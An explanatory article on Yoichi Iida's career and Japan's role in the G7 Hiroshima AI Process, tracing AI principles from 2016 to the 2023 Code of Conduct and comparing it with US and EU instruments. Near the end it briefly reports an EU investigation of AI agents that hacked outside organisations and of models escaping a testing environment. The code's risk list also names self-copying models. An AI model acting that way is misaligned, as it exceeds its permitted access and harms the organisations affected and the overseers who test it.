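# Yoichi Iida and Japan's role in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

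## Iida's career and Japan's work on AI rules, 2016 to 2022

Yoichi Iida is a Japanese government official who chaired the working group in which the Group of Seven (G7) countries negotiated the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. The process is the G7's work on rules for advanced AI systems, the G7's term for the most capable AI models, including the generative models behind chatbots. Its main product is the Code of Conduct, a voluntary list of actions for the developers of these systems. As chair, Iida ran the talks but could not impose a text on other governments. He had already done the same job in the G7 and the G20, and had chaired a committee at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

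### Iida's posts

Iida studied economics at the University of Tokyo and in 1988 joined the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, which later became part of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). He was seconded to the OECD secretariat's division for information, computers and communications in 1991–93, according to Informa Connect's *Yoichi Iida*, a May 2025 conference biography that is the fullest public account of his career. In a 2022 interview for *Inside the OECD*, he described his early work at the ministry as international telecoms policy. This background is relevant because the first Japanese papers on AI rules came from a telecoms ministry and treat AI largely as something that runs on networks.

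Three of Iida's later posts were directly relevant to AI. He chaired the G7 working group on information and communication technology (ICT) in 2016 and the G20's Digital Economy Task Force in 2019. In November 2019, OECD members elected him chair of their Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which the OECD (2025) now calls the Digital Policy Committee. He started in January 2020, according to *Yoichi Iida*, his profile on the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) website.

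Iida's titles at the ministry changed over time, so sources give different ones. His undated GPAI profile lists him as deputy director-general for G7 and G20 relations. By April 2024 he had left that post, and *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024), an event notice from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists him as assistant vice minister for international affairs. By May 2025 he was special policy adviser to the minister. The title page of his November 2025 slides, *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* ("The state of governance discussions in the digital field, including AI"; 飯田, 2025), lists three posts: adviser to MIC, chair of the OECD committee, and chair of the Friends Group, the countries that have declared support for the Hiroshima AI Process.

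It is unclear whether he still holds those posts in late 2026. MIC's account of the Friends Group's March 2026 meeting names ministers, speakers and moderators but not Iida (*Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026). Searches for him also turn up a different official of the same name. According to SICW's *Mr Iida Yoichi*, that official spent 33 years at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and became Japan's National Cyber Director in July 2025.

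### What the G7 and the OECD can do

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The G7 has no parliament, court or permanent staff. One member holds the presidency each year, hosts the meetings and chairs the working groups in which officials prepare texts for ministers and leaders. All members must agree on the wording, but the texts are not legally binding. Japan held the presidency in 2016 and 2023, which is why Iida served as chair in those years.

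The OECD is more of an institution, with a secretariat in Paris and standing committees of national officials. It can adopt decisions that bind its members, but on AI it has issued a recommendation, which is not binding. In both bodies, governments agree on a text about AI, and each government then decides what to do about it.

Texts of this sort are soft law, meaning non-binding principles, codes and guidelines that carry no legal penalty. Their drafters often aim at interoperability, which means making different countries' AI rules understandable and compatible enough for one developer to work under all of them. This is less ambitious than a single world rulebook, since each country keeps its own law. The case for interoperability is that AI services will cross national borders over networks, so countries need to discuss them together, as the MIC official Yukiko Tsuchiya told a UN forum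 on the information society (Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*).

### The Takamatsu proposal of 2016

Japan used its 2016 presidency to revive the meeting of G7 ICT ministers, which had not taken place for 21 years. Two weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times (2016) reported that the internal affairs minister, Sanae Takaichi, would present eight principles for AI research and development and call for deeper discussion with bodies such as the OECD. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) linked the plan to worries that AI programs might run out of control and harm people, or leak personal data, and noted that some experts expected AI to overtake the human brain by 2045. It also reported that the government wanted international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply".

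Takaichi brought a milder proposal to the meeting, held in the city of Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April. In a one-page handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, MIC proposed only that discussions begin on an international guideline for developers to take into account. The ministry cited the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as its reference. The OECD's privacy guidelines date from 1980 and have never been binding in themselves, but many countries later wrote their ideas into law.

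At the closing press conference, Takaichi said that people expect AI to match human intelligence some day, according to MIC's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). She wanted the G7 to lead, with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, in assessing AI's effects and developing principles for it. When a Kyodo reporter asked the British minister, Ed Vaizey, about the eight rules, he praised Japan's "very sensible approach" and offered to work with Japan to refine them, but he did not accept them.

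The joint declaration did not include the principles. It mentioned AI in one of its 34 paragraphs, in a list with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics. The ministers undertook to consider the wider social and economic effects of such technologies while staying "technology neutral" (G7, 2016). According to Tsuchiya's slides, however, the participating countries agreed to Takaichi's proposal. Both accounts can be true if the ministers agreed only to hold a discussion, which was all the handout had requested.

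Iida chaired the working group that discussed the declaration, and the GPAI profile credits that group with proposing an international discussion on AI principles. Tsuchiya credits the minister, Takaichi. Both can be true, since officials prepare what ministers present, but the handout names no author and neither account attributes the eight principles to Iida himself. Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025, as she noted in her address to the Friends Group the following March (Takaichi (2026), in *Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan*).

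### The draft guidelines of 2017

MIC gave the drafting to the Conference toward AI Network Society, a panel of industry and university experts that the ministry's policy research institute had convened in 2016. On 28 July 2017 the panel published its "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions", which MIC announced in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The draft kept all eight Takamatsu principles and added a ninth, collaboration. The table compares the handout with Tsuchiya's summary of the draft.

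| Principle | Handout, April 2016 | Draft guidelines, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | (not included) | Pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with one another |
| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to verifying inputs and outputs and explaining the system's judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
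| Safety | Consider the danger to the lives and bodies of users and third parties | The same, with property added |
| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | Pay attention to security |
| Privacy | Consider the privacy of users and third parties | The same |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | The same |
| User assistance | Consider how the system can help users and offer them choices | The same |
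| Accountability | Achieve accountability to users and other stakeholders | Make efforts to fulfil accountability |

Most of the wording changes softened the text, with "ensure" becoming "pay attention to" in three places. This is limited evidence, since the right-hand column relies on one-line English summaries and the draft included comments on each principle. Still, the change fits the draft's stated philosophy. The panel wanted non-binding soft law whose users would share good practice across borders, a balance between benefits and risks, no excessive burden on developers, and regular revision. Much of this returned in 2023. The 2017 principles also use the word "interoperability", under collaboration, but there it means machines working together, not compatible legal systems as it did later.

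G7 ministers next met in Turin in September 2017. Their declaration adopted the phrase "human-centric A.I.", and an annex traced the debate back to Takamatsu and cited the MIC panel's guidelines as an example of the exchanges that followed. The ministers recognised a need for more discussion but did not endorse the guidelines.

### The OECD and G20 principles of 2019

The discussion then moved to the OECD, which had followed it from the start. MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* lists Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, as an observer at Takamatsu. In October 2017 the OECD and MIC held a two-day conference on AI policy in Paris, and from May 2018 an expert group under the OECD's digital economy committee worked on principles. On 22 May 2019 the OECD adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI policy.

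The Recommendation contains the OECD AI Principles, which come in two halves. As Iida (2024), in *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, outlined them, the first half sets out five values for AI systems:

- benefit to people and the planet
- human rights, values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half makes five recommendations to governments, covering research, data and computing resources, the policy and regulatory environment, jobs and skills, and international cooperation and measurement.

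In a timeline in his 2025 slides, Iida shows three Japanese texts as inputs to the OECD's expert group: the 2017 draft, a 2018 MIC draft on the use of AI, and the Cabinet Office's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The final version of the Social Principles appeared only in March 2019, two months before the OECD acted, so it had little time to shape the result. The 2017 draft and the OECD principles both include transparency, safety, security and accountability, and the Japanese principle on human dignity resembles the OECD's value on human rights. But these ideas were already in wide circulation. The Asilomar AI Principles, which an international group of experts issued in 2017, cover much of the same ground, so the overlap does not prove that the OECD drew on the Japanese draft. The OECD text also has a heading on fairness, which has no counterpart among the nine Japanese principles,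 and its whole second half is addressed to governments, whereas MIC's panel had written for developers. It is safer to conclude only that Japan opened the intergovernmental discussion early and contributed drafts to it. The record does not show which OECD sentences, if any, originated in Tokyo.

Iida's personal role is clearer in 2019, when Japan held the G20 presidency and he chaired the task force that discussed and endorsed the G20 AI Principles. G20 ministers agreed the principles in June. In *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* ("International rule-making on AI and the impact of generative AI"), written for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, 上河辺 notes that the ministers derived them from the OECD's Recommendation and made them non-binding. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which belongs to the OECD, so within weeks a text from a group of mostly rich democracies had the assent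 of a much more mixed group. Agreement was easier because the principles were non-binding and no government had to change anything at home.

Six months after the OECD adopted its own AI principles, Iida was elected chair of the committee that had worked on them, so he did not chair that work.

### The Global Partnership on AI, and the position by 2022

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in June 2020 to bring governments together with outside experts on particular projects, rather than to write another list of principles. It took its values from the OECD Recommendation and placed its secretariat at the OECD. One example of its work is a 2023 report proposing that developers show they can reliably detect a foundation model's output before releasing the model. Japan hosted GPAI's 2022 summit in Tokyo. Iida co-chaired GPAI's steering committee and by April 2024 chaired its executive committee.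 GPAI had 46 participating countries and regions as of April 2026, according to *What is GPAI?*, a page by NICT, Japan's national institute for communications research.

At home, Japan relied on voluntary guidelines, and MIC was only one of the authorities writing them. 上河辺 lists MIC's August 2019 guidelines for firms that provide AI services or use them in business, and the economy ministry's July 2021 guidelines for developers, operators and data companies, which were revised in January 2022. The European Union, by contrast, proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021. A company that sold the same system in Tokyo and Paris could therefore expect voluntary guidance in one and legal duties in the other, which made interoperability between the two approaches a practical concern for anyone chairing a G7 negotiation.

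ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, weeks before Japan's next G7 presidency began. In *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, the computer scientist Ken Sakamura (2023) wrote that the challenges the G20 principles had placed in the near future were now urgent, and that the OECD's principles remained abstract because they did not assume specific generative AI technologies. Sakamura wanted each G7 country to bring a draft of concrete rules to Hiroshima, including standard rules for the human feedback that companies use to train their models.

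## How the G7 reached agreement in 2023

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on principles and a voluntary code for AI developers, although they disagreed about whether AI needed binding law. The fullest inside account comes from Iida, who had also chaired the group that prepared that spring's meeting of digital ministers, according to his speaker profile for Asia Tech x Singapore (2025). He described the talks to the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto on 8 October, three weeks before the leaders released the code. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023), which has "software" where Iida clearly means "soft law".

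Iida spoke as chair, at a forum Japan was hosting, while the talks were still under way, so he had reasons to present them well. But he also described a failed attempt of his own, which makes his account more believable. Daisuke Hayashi of the World Bank, which took part in the G7's digital discussions for the first time that year, told the same session that he recognised how hard it had been to reach consensus within the G7.

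### From a shared direction to interoperability

At the start of 2023 the group was trying to bridge the gaps between members' rules, and was not discussing generative AI in particular. The European Union was moving towards binding law, while the United States, Japan and others preferred soft law, "at least at the time", as Iida put it. He wanted the group to share one policy direction, and began by encouraging the Europeans to accept the importance of an open environment for innovation based on soft law.

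His argument drew on the EU's own AI Act, then still a bill. European officials had told him that the Act would regulate only high-risk systems and treat a few risks as unacceptable, leaving most AI systems unregulated. On that view, Europe and Japan already agreed about most of the market. Their disagreement was about the high-risk systems, for which the EU wanted legal duties.

The timing also made agreement harder. In May, RTÉ reported that members of the European Parliament had just taken a first step towards rules covering ChatGPT, with a full vote and negotiations with member states still to come. A European official who endorsed soft law in the G7 would have weakened the case for the bill at home. Iida said only that it was "a little bit difficult for us to find a landing point" while the Europeans were debating a binding framework internally.

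Iida turned the talks to interoperability. He argued that companies work under several legal systems at once and need each one to be transparent and predictable, whether it rests on law or on voluntary guidance. The G7 ministers accepted this at their meeting in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. In their declaration, they stressed interoperability between AI governance frameworks while recognising that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" (G7, 2023).

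Every government could sign that sentence because each could keep its preferred instrument, such as the EU's bill or Japan's guidelines. The declaration also set no test of interoperability that governments had to meet.

Part of Iida's first aim survived. The ministers also agreed that AI policies and regulations should be risk-based, so as "to preserve an open and enabling environment" for AI. The AI Act is risk-based, and Iida had asked the Europeans to accept the open environment. This was an easy concession because the ministers traced the same phrase to the OECD principles, which they all already supported. Their agreement left out the claim that soft law was the way to achieve such an environment.

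In an action plan annexed to the declaration, the G7 (2023) ministers promised to pursue interoperability by encouraging the use of international technical standards, holding a workshop on tools such as risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes, and working on metrics with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO. No member agreed to accept another member's audits or certificates, so a developer that satisfied one government might have to repeat the process for the next. The plan also did not settle whether voluntary commitments were enough for the riskiest systems, the question on which Iida's first attempt had failed.

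### Generative AI and the leaders' mandate

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, about six weeks before the Takasaki meeting. Iida recalled that generative AI came up "all of a sudden", probably in March or even April, when it was too late to prepare a proper text on it. Press reports support his account of the pressure, though not the details. A source at the meeting said that all the ministers had talked about AI, and one participant called the discussions "very intense", according to Asia News Network (2023). In the declaration, the ministers planned only more talks, on governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

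The leaders adopted that list almost unchanged at their Hiroshima summit. In their communiqué of 20 May, they told ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process" for members to discuss generative AI by the end of the year, with help from the OECD and GPAI. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) reproduces the passage, which does not request a code of conduct.

The EU and the United States were already working on a voluntary code for AI companies, which the European Commission's executive vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, announced on 31 May at a meeting of their joint Trade and Technology Council in Sweden. It was to contain non-binding standards on risk audits and transparency, and the two sides would put it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023). Vestager wanted a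 code because she expected the EU's own law to have no effect for two or three years "in the best possible case", as quoted in Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT*. She hoped that invited partners such as India and Indonesia would join the G7 in filling the gap. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, also spoke of a gap between a technology's arrival and governments working out how to regulate it. He wanted the code open to "all like-minded countries", according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023).

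These statements help to explain how the Europeans could agree to a voluntary text a few weeks after resisting a soft-law direction. Iida had asked them to accept soft law as the common policy, and Vestager accepted it as a stopgap, with binding law to follow. Japan could then treat the code as the policy itself while the EU treated it as a temporary measure, without having to settle which it was.

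Iida did not mention the transatlantic draft in Kyoto, and the public record does not show how much of it was included in the final code. But his ministry was in touch with Vestager. 上河辺 cites an MIC notice that covers the working group's July session and a bilateral meeting with her.

### The working group and the September statement

MIC set up the Hiroshima working group on 30 May, together with Japan's Digital Agency and economy ministry. Its members were the national representatives who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting and settled on interoperability in April. They went on to draft the code. 上河辺 dates the first session to 31 May, the day of Vestager's announcement, and the second to 5 July. Iida spoke of "dozens" of online meetings between June and October, probably counting later and less formal ones as well.

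In June Japan sent the other members a questionnaire about generative AI, and the OECD turned the answers into a report for ministers. Every respondent named disinformation and the associated manipulation of opinion as a risk. Most also named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy.

Ayako Takemi of the University of Tokyo, who has advised the Japanese government, gives questionnaires, consultations and meetings much of the credit for the agreement. In *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, Takemi argues that they gave the participants a shared vocabulary. This is plausible for the list of risks, which the ministers took from the OECD report. It explains less about the dispute over law, on which members remained as far apart as before.

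The ministers approved an interim statement on 7 September. They met by video for only one hour, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023), so officials must have done most of the drafting beforehand. In the statement, the ministers listed ten items that principles for developers "could include" and committed themselves to a code of conduct based on such principles (G7, 2023). They also restated more plainly the April agreement that each jurisdiction could apply the principles through legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture.

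The ministers acknowledged that developers, deployers and users share responsibility for AI risks. They addressed developers first because the technology was improving quickly and because its developers "play a critical role in this moment". Iida said in Kyoto that the working group considered the development stage the most urgent, and that principles for service providers, deployers and end users would follow in the second half of the work.

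The G7 probably had practical reasons too. Few developers make the most capable models, and a flaw in one of their models reaches every business that builds on it. There are far more deployers, including hospitals, banks and schools, so a single set of actions for all of them would have been much harder to write by the end of the year. The code Vestager had announced was also for companies developing AI.

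### The consultation in Kyoto

The Internet Governance Forum was the G7's main chance to hear from outsiders before the leaders acted. Iida's panel on 8 October included representatives of Meta, Microsoft, the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks and the governments of Indonesia and Brazil, as well as Amrita Choudhury of the Indian civil society group CCAOI. Digital Watch's *Opening Session* (2023) lists Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta and the journalist Maria Ressa as speakers at a larger session the next day.

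Some of the guests questioned the G7's standing to write rules for everyone. Choudhury welcomed the idea of bringing in more countries, because the process otherwise "remains an exclusive club of seven countries". Iida replied that the G7 had never tried to be exclusive. Luciano Mazza de Andrade of Brazil's foreign ministry praised Japan's leadership but warned against spreading the work across many forums. He wanted an overarching discussion at the United Nations, where every country has a seat.

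The consultation probably didn't change much. Iida described his session as "one of the very first steps" in sharing the group's ideas more widely, and by then the ten items were a month old. The code was released three weeks later. That left time to adjust the wording, but not to reconsider the choice of a G7 code for developers.

### From ten items to eleven principles

The G7 leaders released the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct on 30 October. The table compares the September items with the final principles, which the ministers reprinted in December (G7, 2023).

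| Subject | September item | Final principle |
|---|---|---|
| Risks before release | Take safety measures and consider societal risks before deployment | Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle |
| Problems after release | "Endeavor" to identify and mitigate vulnerabilities | Identify and mitigate them and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse |
| Public reporting | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | The same, with accountability added as an aim |
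| Information sharing | Work towards sharing with governments, civil society and academia | The same, with industry and the reporting of incidents added |
| Risk policies | Develop and disclose them | Develop, implement and disclose them |
| Security | Invest in controls, including against insider threats | Invest in and implement controls, including physical security |
| AI-generated content | Develop and deploy watermarking or similar techniques | The same, "where technically feasible" |
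| Research priorities | Societal, environmental and safety risks | Societal, safety and security risks |
| Global challenges | Prioritise systems that address climate, health or education | The same |
| Technical standards | Advance their development and align with them | Advance their development and, where appropriate, adopt them |
| Data | (no item) | Implement appropriate data input measures and protect personal data and intellectual property |

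Japan's draft had become softer between 2016 and 2017, but the 2023 text mostly became firmer. The drafters removed "endeavor", added "implement" for both risk policies and security, and mentioned incidents twice, where the September list had left them out. In exchange for some of these changes, they added qualifiers such as "where appropriate". They also dropped environmental risk from the research item.

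The eleventh principle, on copyright and data protection, was the main addition. Most members had named both as risks in June, but in September the ministers said only that they would continue to consider them. The final principle covers both in a single line and does not define the word "appropriate", so countries with different copyright laws could all accept it.

The drafters generally kept the wording somewhat abstract so that parties with different perspectives could agree, as the Government of Japan (2024) has acknowledged. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, thought the amount of detail they included was a great achievement in the circumstances.

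### What other governments said about the agreement

Short accounts from other governments add to Iida's. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reports, citing German government circles, that the G7 reached agreement while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was in the United States to coordinate on AI. If this is right, ministers settled at least some of the last points outside the working group. This is a single brief report with unnamed sources, and it does not identify those points.

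European officials described the code much as Vestager had in May. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, told the Kyoto forum that it would act as a bridge until regulation was in place, as Foo (2023) reported for Reuters. On the day of the code's release, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented it as a complement to the binding rules that EU legislators were finalising. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the G7 texts reflected "EU values". These statements suggest that the Europeans had more to do with the code than Iida's account from the chair indicates, though they are consistent with his story of a failed first attempt followed by a narrower agreement.

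### The December framework

The *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit opened, also told ministers to finish a full policy framework by the end of the year. They finished it on 1 December. The framework has four parts: the OECD report, the Guiding Principles for all AI actors, the Code of Conduct, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation.

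The promised work on other AI actors was modest. Instead of writing separate principles for deployers and users, the ministers applied the existing eleven to everyone "when and as relevant and appropriate", and conceded that only developers could carry out some elements. They added a twelfth, which asks all AI actors to improve digital literacy and share information about emerging risks. Only developers got a code of conduct. The ministers had just a month after the leaders' statement to do this work.

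The ministers also repeated, almost word for word, their April sentence about interoperability and instruments that "may vary". Seven months after Takasaki, the G7 had agreed on what developers should do, but not on whether the law should require it. Peter Schildkraut and Paula Millar, of the law firm Arnold & Porter, were sceptical of the result in *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024). Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) are more positive. They compared AI regulation across the G7 and found it highly interoperable with the code's principles. The two views can be reconciled, because principles this general fit many kinds of law, and a company can follow all eleven and still face different legal duties in each country. Japan has stayed with soft law. Its later AI Promotion Act avoids direct penalties, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to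 AI Governance*.

The G7 leaders endorsed the framework in a statement on 6 December 2023. *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは* ("What is the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework?", Ema, 2025) lists the statement as the last step of that year in its timeline. Under the ministers' work plan, the process continued during Italy's presidency in 2024.

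## What the Code of Conduct asks of AI developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long, with a preamble and eleven numbered actions. Each action repeats one of the Guiding Principles and then explains how a developer might carry it out. Most of the explanations list things that organisations "should" do. In weaker passages the G7 only encourages organisations to act, and in a few places it writes that they "commit" to something, although the document has no procedure for signing up.

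### Risks before and after release

Under Action 1, the longest of the actions, developers should look for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life, particularly before release. The G7 wants them to combine their own tests with independent external ones. It suggests methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints. Developers should deal with the problems they find and keep their technical documents up to date. They should also try to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that others can work out how the system was built.

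In designing these tests, developers should pay attention, "as appropriate", to seven kinds of danger:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a system that makes it easier for people to develop or use weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- risks to health and safety, including from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
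- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and society, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction in which one event does considerable damage to a whole city, field of activity or community

Some of these harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, were already familiar in 2023, while self-copying models were still largely hypothetical. The G7 does not rank the harms or explain how to test for them, or what result should worry a developer. The entry on models that train other models has since become more topical. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission's AI Office covered the automation of AI research in a November briefing to an advisory forum.

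Under Action 2, developers should watch for and respond to vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. The G7 encourages developers to let users and outside researchers report problems, for example by offering bounties or prizes, and to keep records of reported incidents.

### Public reports and incidents

Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. It should cover the following:

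- the safety, security, societal and human rights evaluations they carried out
- what the system can do, and its significant limitations
- its effects on matters such as bias and privacy
- the results of red-teaming

The report should be clear enough that the businesses and people using the system can interpret its output. This reporting requirement is the easiest action for an outsider to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model. The report's quality is harder to judge because the G7 asks only for "meaningful information", and a developer could argue that a thin report meets that standard.

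Under Action 4, developers should share information with one another, governments, civil society and academia, including evaluation reports and details of security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They should also report incidents, but the G7 does not define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive the reports. Reporting should protect intellectual property, which gives companies a reason to withhold technical details.

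### Governance, security and AI-generated content

Action 5 asks developers to adopt and disclose risk management policies, update them regularly and train staff in their duties under them. Developers should also disclose their privacy policies where appropriate, including how they treat user prompts.

Action 6 is about security, and much of it concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. Under the Code, developers should therefore store them securely, limit access to them and run a programme to detect insider threats. The G7 warns against "unsanctioned release" of weights but does not discuss the many developers who publish theirs on purpose.

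Under Action 7, developers should use watermarks or similar techniques, "where technically feasible", to let users identify AI-generated content. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let people check whether a particular item came from the developer's system. The G7 encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

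### Research, standards and data

Actions 8 to 10 are broader and harder to check. Action 8 calls for research and investment to reduce risks, on topics from protecting children to preventing disinformation. The drafters dropped environmental risk from the principle itself, but the explanation beneath it still mentions environmental and climate impacts. Action 9 asks developers to prioritize systems that address problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education. Almost any large developer can point to such a project. Action 10 encourages work on international technical standards, including for testing, watermarking, cybersecurity and public reporting.

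Action 11 covers data, privacy and intellectual property. In its title, the G7 tells developers to "implement" appropriate measures, but in the explanation it mostly encourages them to do so. Developers might, for example, use training techniques that preserve privacy, or test that a system does not reveal confidential data. The G7 also encourages "appropriate safeguards" for copyright, but does not mention licences, payment or a way for authors to keep their work out of training data.

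The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* contains a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and emerging risks, that is not in the Code. Under it, AI actors should, where appropriate, improve their own and others' understanding of AI, including how advanced AI can make disinformation worse. The principle has no detailed actions attached, so a hospital or school that uses a chatbot gets far less guidance than the company that built it.

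### What the wording leaves open

The Code is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the G7 sets no threshold of computing power or capability, and no date for comparing systems. A model that was among the most advanced in October 2023 would not be in late 2026, and it is unclear whether the Code still covers its developer. It is also unclear whether the Code covers a company that adapts another developer's model. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably left the definition loose to allow for future advances.

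The acceptable level of risk is just as unclear. Testing should help to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks". The preamble comes closer to a prohibition, stating that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, undermine democratic values or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". But the Code does not tell developers what to do if their safeguards fail, and it gives no example of a test result that should stop a release, so each company decides when a risk is substantial.

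The company also does most of the checking. Action 1 calls for independent external testing, but the G7 does not specify who should choose the testers, how much access they should have or whether they may publish their findings. In the preamble, the G7 encourages self-assessment and promises to develop proposals for monitoring tools, a promise that led to the OECD-run Reporting Framework.

The Code has no penalty for breaches, no complaints procedure and no means of expelling a company. A developer that ignored all eleven actions would face consequences only if it also broke a law or a contract, or if customers and the public reacted.

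### The US commitments of July 2023

Three months before the G7 released the Code, several American companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out.

Parts of the Code closely follow this document. Both texts state that cyber capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Both suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who find weaknesses, and their passages on insider threats are nearly identical. The Code also refers to organisations "making these commitments", though that phrase better fits a document with named participants. The G7 drafters very probably worked from the American text, either directly or through the transatlantic draft that Vestager had announced in May.

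The Code of Conduct also lists dangers that the US commitments do not, namely nuclear risks, models that train other models, threats to democratic values and chain reactions. It covers copyright too, which the US commitments leave out. The scope of the US commitments is clearer, however. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The White House named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models that new ones would have to exceed.

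### The EU code of practice in 2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is also voluntary, but it is tied to a binding law, the AI Act. Independent experts prepared the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that do not sign must still show compliance in some other way.

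| | Hiroshima Code of Conduct | US commitments | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "The most advanced AI systems" | Mainly generative models beyond the July 2023 frontier | General-purpose models, with a safety chapter for the most advanced |
| Participants | Any organisation may endorse it | Named companies | 21 full signatories; xAI signed only the safety chapter |
| Copyright | Encourages safeguards | Not covered | Has its own chapter |
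| Outside check | External testing, on unspecified terms | External red-teaming, on unspecified terms | AI Office supervises compliance with the AI Act |
| After a breach | No provision | No provision | Possible enforcement if the company has broken the AI Act |

The AI Office began enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). It can demand information, obtain access to models and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks after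 enforcement began.

The Act and the Code cover overlapping dangers. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules for the most advanced models cover weapons risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. They also cover "loss of control". The Code has no general entry for this, and its closest item concerns models that copy themselves.

An EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic shows how the Code and the AI Act differ in practice. The investigation concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations and has raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Code is clearer on this point, since action 1 applies throughout development and calls for testing in secure environments. But the Code gives nobody the power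 to question a company about its tests, while the Commission has that power even though it is uncertain what the AI Act covers.

### Criticisms and replies

Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the Code but argue that its "lack of specificity" limits its practical use. In an earlier version of their study, CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, they wrote more bluntly that the Code was not specific enough "to serve as useful material guidance". They want the G7 to agree on a glossary and on criteria for identifying advanced AI systems, such as the amount of computation or the size and quality of the training data. They also propose risk categories, standard formats for transparency and incident reports, common audit procedures, and ways for people harmed by AI to get redress.

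The Code's text supports most of this criticism. It does not define its central terms, and two companies could follow action 3 and still publish reports that nobody can compare. The criticism is weaker on the risks themselves. Habuka and Socol de la Osa ask for a list of typical risks, including false outputs, deepfakes and changes to the job market, but action 1 already has a list, which includes several more serious risks than these. Action 1 does not provide a way to decide which systems need the most scrutiny.

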